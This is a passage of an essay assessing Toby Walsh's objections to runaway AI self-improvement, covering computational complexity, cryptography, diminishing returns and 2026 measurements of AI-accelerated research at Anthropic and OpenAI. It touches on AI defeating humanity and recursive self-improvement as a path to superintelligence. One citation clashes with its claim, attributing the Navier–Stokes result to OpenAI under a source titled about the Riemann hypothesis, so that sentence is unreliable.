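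In 1994 Walsh and Ian Gent reported that some random problems in regions that researchers had thought easy took orders of magnitude longer to solve than the worst ones in the supposedly hard region. Solvers can handle planning problems with millions of variables, but they struggle to prove that a random list near 4.27 has no solution once it has more than several hundred. So you can't tell how hard an input will be from its size or from the name of the problem.

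### Chess and mathematical proof

The proof that chess on n by n boards takes exponential time sets no limit on the ordinary 8-by-8 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the best move in each. But there are around 10⁴⁴ positions, and a computer examining 10¹⁸ a second would need more than 10¹⁸ years to examine them all. Chess programs therefore look some moves ahead and estimate who is winning, so they play imperfectly but still beat every human.

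Human players cannot solve chess either. Aaronson, quoted by Branwen, made the general point that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones evolution gave us, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Like Yampolskiy's reply about undecidable problems, Aaronson's remark concerns superhuman intelligence and does not show that intelligence will grow exponentially.

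Mathematical proof is a more demanding test, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue from this that open questions will remain difficult for computers to settle for essentially the same reason they are difficult for people. They treat the search for proofs as a single problem whose inputs are all possible statements, and assume that its theoretical difficulty is a fair measure of the difficulty mathematicians face.

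Dean and Naibo tested their view on three earlier successes of AI. In one, from 2016, researchers used a SAT solver to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, but the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. Dean and Naibo classed all three successes as brute-force search applied to logically simple statements, and argued that foreseeable results of this kind would not count against their view.

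Their examples of open questions included the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with the help of an AI model in September 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines of code long and that two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its library endorsed it the next day.

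The Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, so no computer could have proved it by checking them one at a time. Alpöge's account does not sound like brute force either, since it describes moving from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, with a crucial suggestion from Claude late in the argument.

The undecidability theorem still holds, and there will always be open questions, as Dean and Naibo stress. But the theorem turned out to be a poor guide to which questions AI could settle, because mathematicians do not choose their questions at random from all possible statements. A machine that answers the questions they care about does not need a method for the rest.

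### Chaos and cryptography

For some problems, none of these workarounds helps. A complexity theorist who posts on Reddit as lazygraduatestudent agreed with much of Branwen's essay, but argued that AI may never predict chaotic systems very well. In such a system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only ten days. Lack of information limits the forecast as much as lack of computing power does, so a faster computer cannot solve the problem.

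Branwen replied with a saying attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. That is optimistic, because weather forecasts have improved greatly since von Neumann's time but weather control has advanced little beyond cloud seeding. lazygraduatestudent also suspected that an AI could not accurately predict how the world would respond to its political manoeuvres. Nobody in the exchange gave measurements. People face the same limits on prediction and control, so these limits count against an all-powerful AI more than against a superhuman one.

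Cryptography is different because people choose the inputs to be hard. In RSA, anyone can quickly multiply two large random primes, while an eavesdropper has to find them from the product. lazygraduatestudent thought people could use such systems to keep messages secret even from a superintelligence. Branwen answered that an attacker doesn't need to break the code if it can break into the computer at either end.

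In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term*, an essay on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, Keith Adams (2026) proposes using hard problems as obstacles to AI, as cryptographers use them against eavesdroppers. Adams argues that hardness has a technical definition while "intelligence" does not, and that natural problems will constrain any AI, however clever, even if nobody builds such obstacles. But people routinely solve the essay's three examples of hard problems (travelling salesman, satisfiability and knapsack) well enough for practical purposes.

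Adams also wrote that serious people mostly do not worry about AI making cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is such a strong mathematical edifice. But the difficulty of breaking RSA, or any other public-key system, is an assumption that nobody has proved. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough, because it would only establish hardness in the worst case, and a cryptographic system has to be hard to break for nearly every key.

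The claim was out of date within eight months. In late November, Basu and Sabin reported rumours that AI companies were holding back cryptographic discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the affected systems. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed this.

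The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The separate lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November do concern those standards. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent, where n measures the size of one component of the lattice. The standards fix n at 256. With a constant of 1, the formula would give only 2⁶⁴ steps, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, puts the actual number of operations far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ even for the smallest versions in use. Previously known attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are far beyond practical reach. The group expects improvements to the new attack but does not know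 whether they will ever threaten real systems. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

Problems designed to be hard may well stop a superhuman AI, but people have to choose ones that really are hard, and the AI may discover before they do that a chosen problem can be solved in practice.

### NP-hard tasks within self-improvement

Complexity can slow recursive self-improvement only if designing better AI involves solving hard problems, and some of that work does. Laying out circuits involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, and managing a program's memory involves graph colouring, both of which are NP-hard. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that linked points always differ. It arises when a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, assigns values to a processor's few fastest storage slots. The values are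 the points, the slots are the colours, and a link joins two values that the compiled program needs at the same time.

When a compiler runs out of slots, it moves a value to slower memory and continues. In the mid-2000s, several researchers found that if the compiler first rewrites a program so that each variable receives a value in only one place, a fast method can always colour the resulting network with the fewest possible colours. But choosing which values to move to slower memory remains NP-hard. The 85,900-point tour came from chip-making at Bell Labs, where a laser had to visit each point.

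An imperfect layout makes a chip somewhat slower or larger, but it does not prevent the design of the next one. NP-hardness would stop runaway self-improvement only if the losses from imperfect heuristics grew from one generation to the next until they cancelled the gains, and nothing in complexity theory shows that they do.

AI can also improve the heuristics. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues had AI agents rewrite SAT solvers, which chip designers use to check their circuits. The agents started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition. In each cycle they planned a change, wrote the code and tested it on that year's problems, and automatic checks discarded versions that gave wrong answers or ran much slower. After 70 cycles, the researchers tested the best solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which had not been used in development.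 The top one solved 347, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same hardware.

This is a gain of 4% in one tool, and the agents' underlying models did not change, so it is not recursive self-improvement. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, and agents that started without rules from the researchers consistently did worse. Still, the agents improved a method for an NP-hard problem without relying on faster hardware.

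## Walsh's five other objections to runaway self-improvement

Walsh's five other objections are about self-improvement itself, so experience with AI research is more directly relevant to them than to the complexity argument. Complexity theory doesn't show how much work each round of self-improvement takes.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence. He is responding to believers in a singularity, who often point out that computers are faster than brains and keep getting faster. Adapting an image from Vinge, he writes that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. People also need years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

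Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He grants that dogs may lack the necessary brain structures, but cites people who have near-normal abilities despite missing much of their brain. He considers the argument speculation until someone can speed up an accurately simulated dog. This reply leaves the question open but does not refute Walsh.

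But speed matters a great deal once a machine can already do the research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, even though the systems only get faster, not smarter. Real chip research, however, also has to wait for experiments and factories, which do not speed up just because the researchers think faster.

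In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad supports Walsh's objection with figures. The transistor count of the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

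For chess and Go, however, this depends on the scale. Ratings in both games are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that chess programs whose ratings rise linearly are improving exponentially in terms of those odds. Walsh himself made the same point about scales, and it weakens this evidence for his side.

### The human level as a tipping point

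Second, Walsh disputes the idea that a runaway begins when machines reach human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, expected machines to pass quickly from the human level to well beyond it. Walsh sees intelligence as a spectrum running from cockroach through mouse to human, and asks whether a machine has to surpass the average human or the smartest who ever lived. A common reply is that humans are special because only they can design intelligent machines. Walsh objects that this assumes the conclusion that humans are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start a runaway.

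Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. On this view, human intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal machine, which can run any program.

This does not answer the objection. The thesis does not cover how long a computation takes, and ordinary computers, apart from their limited memory, have been universal in this sense for decades without redesigning themselves. The equivalence also holds for anyone who can follow instructions reliably, so it does not show which level of human ability would start a runaway.

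A more relevant threshold is the ability to do AI research as well as current researchers. Machines can cross it gradually, taking over the work task by task. Ord counts the whole process as recursive self-improvement, including the stage when people still do almost all the work. Walsh is right that nothing special has to happen at the human level, but that also means self-improvement could speed up before machines reach it.

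### Doing a task and improving the learner

Walsh considers his third objection one of the strongest. He argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to learn. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. People had made every improvement to the algorithms. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning in general.

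Walsh was answering David Chalmers, who thought that people who built a human-level AI by machine learning would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

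Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, but it does not show that the machine could improve its successors much further. Yampolskiy concedes this and calls the objection probably the strongest of the six.

Walsh's observation about 2016 is out of date, because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. According to *Notes*, a list of short research updates from the evaluation group METR, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers have sped up by a factor of more than two but far less than eight. Walsh's objection, however, is about the results of research, to which code is an input.

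METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

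So progress has probably sped up, but it is harder to show that AI is the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

A change in training may instead explain the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good answers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so each company sped up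 once. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist suggests that the second may be the same change in training reaching Anthropic later. The public data fit this account well. METR's private evidence may count against it, but outsiders cannot tell.

OpenAI's figures are open to the same doubt. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two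 years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and extra computing power at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

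AI looks less impressive in tests on whole pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI had models do tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. Training better models is a different job, and in that job a benchmark score often shows quickly whether an idea works. If METR is right about the cause, AI can double the pace of AI research while still falling short of people at much other work.

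A doubled pace is still not a runaway, because in a runaway the pace would have to keep rising. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings strongly persuaded him that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

### Diminishing returns

Walsh's fourth objection is that improvements may get smaller. If a system starts at level 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, it never gets beyond level 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. If every generation takes the same time, growth this slow is far from a runaway.

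Ord shows that the time per generation matters more than the size of the gains. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, even the harmonic series reaches infinity in finite time. But if every generation takes at least a week, say, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gains. It could still be faster than exponential, so a minimum generation time does not by itself prove Walsh right.

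Thorstad cites evidence that discoveries do get harder. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad uses the chip figure against Bostrom, who had attributed Moore's law to roughly constant effort and concluded that improvement gets easier as systems improve. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, which comes from the problem itself.

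Ramez Naam calculated an example of diminishing returns, which Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam wrote that if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. He appears to reason that twice the ability reaches a level √2 times as high, and √2 divided by 2 is about 0.7.

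The calculation has a flaw. The team, at level 1, built an AI at level 2. If the AI can reach √2 times the level the team reached, its successor is at level 2.83, 41% *above* the AI's own level. Repeating the step gives 3.36, then 3.67, and the levels approach 4 without passing it. Naam's broader claim, that non-linear difficulty makes growth converge, therefore still holds in this version, but only because each generation starts from scratch and gets the same amount of time.

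Branwen also argues that an AI would never have to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent, because it could make an equally intelligent copy of itself with almost no effort. Branwen further objects that Naam holds resources fixed, whereas an AI could acquire more computers when the next improvement required more computation. Branwen adds that intelligence need not grow forever to matter. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cats' brains, probably with diminishing returns, yet people have transformed the planet. This last reply supports the view that superhuman intelligence is possible and would have major consequences, which Walsh does not deny.

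A simple model shows what happens when each generation builds on the last. It is only an illustration. Suppose reaching level I costs Iᵏ units of work in total, and a system at level I does I units of work per unit of time. The cost of rising a little further is kIᵏ⁻¹ per unit of level, so the level grows at the rate

dI/dt = I / (kIᵏ⁻¹) = I²⁻ᵏ / k.

The table shows how long a system that starts at level 1 takes to reach two higher levels.

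| k | Growth | Time to level 10 | Time to level 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite at time 1 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | Like the square of time | 6.5 | 92 |
| 2 | Linear | 18 | 1,998 |
| 3 | Like the square root of time | 149 | 1.5 million |

The level grows without bound in every row, so non-linear difficulty does not force it to converge. But growth is slower than exponential for any k above 1, which is all Walsh needs. In Naam's case, where difficulty grows with the square of the level, growth is linear.

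More hardware multiplies the rate. If hardware grows fourfold a year, the level eventually doubles every year even at k = 3. The pace of this exponential growth depends on investment in computers and would slow once that investment stopped growing.

Moore's law allows a rough estimate of k. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold. Since three million to the power 0.19 is about 18, k would be about 0.19, far below 1. So even Thorstad's example of diminishing returns would permit a runaway if research effort grew in proportion to the number of transistors. Effort could grow much more slowly than that, since an increase of about 7% a year was enough to keep Moore's law going.

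It is doubtful that AI labour translates into progress that well. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Capability comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

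On these figures, ten times the labour produces twice the progress, and AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest could not change, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the most severe bottlenecks that some economists expected, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. Measurements so far cannot settle the matter because, as Ord explains, whether growth runs away depends on the returns at levels that no system has reached.

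### Limits of intelligence

Walsh's last objection before the complexity argument is that intelligence may have limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others may emerge from complex systems, as with Dunbar's number, the estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. But Dunbar derived it from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, so the example suggests a limit that rises with brain size.

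Walsh sees no reason to think that the limits on intelligence are either close to the human level or far above it. His forecast of superhuman machines requires them to be at least somewhat above it. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be so distant that an intelligence explosion would look the same as if there were none. He also speculates that physical constants might change faster than machines approach the limits, which is a much weaker reply.

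Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion could hit long before it reached the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words. Progress could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

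The speed of self-improvement is also limited. Some rounds of improvement take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, while designing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord considers it very unlikely that all of these times can shrink towards zero. He describes a plausible course in which AI first shortens the rounds, making growth faster than exponential for a while. When the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential at machine speed, then finally levels off.

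This course includes the exponential growth that Walsh doubts, even though it ends at a ceiling. How far machines would surpass people depends on the height of the ceiling, which nobody knows. Thorstad warns against extending a steep curve too far, citing a 1960 model in which world population grew hyperbolically and became infinite in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.
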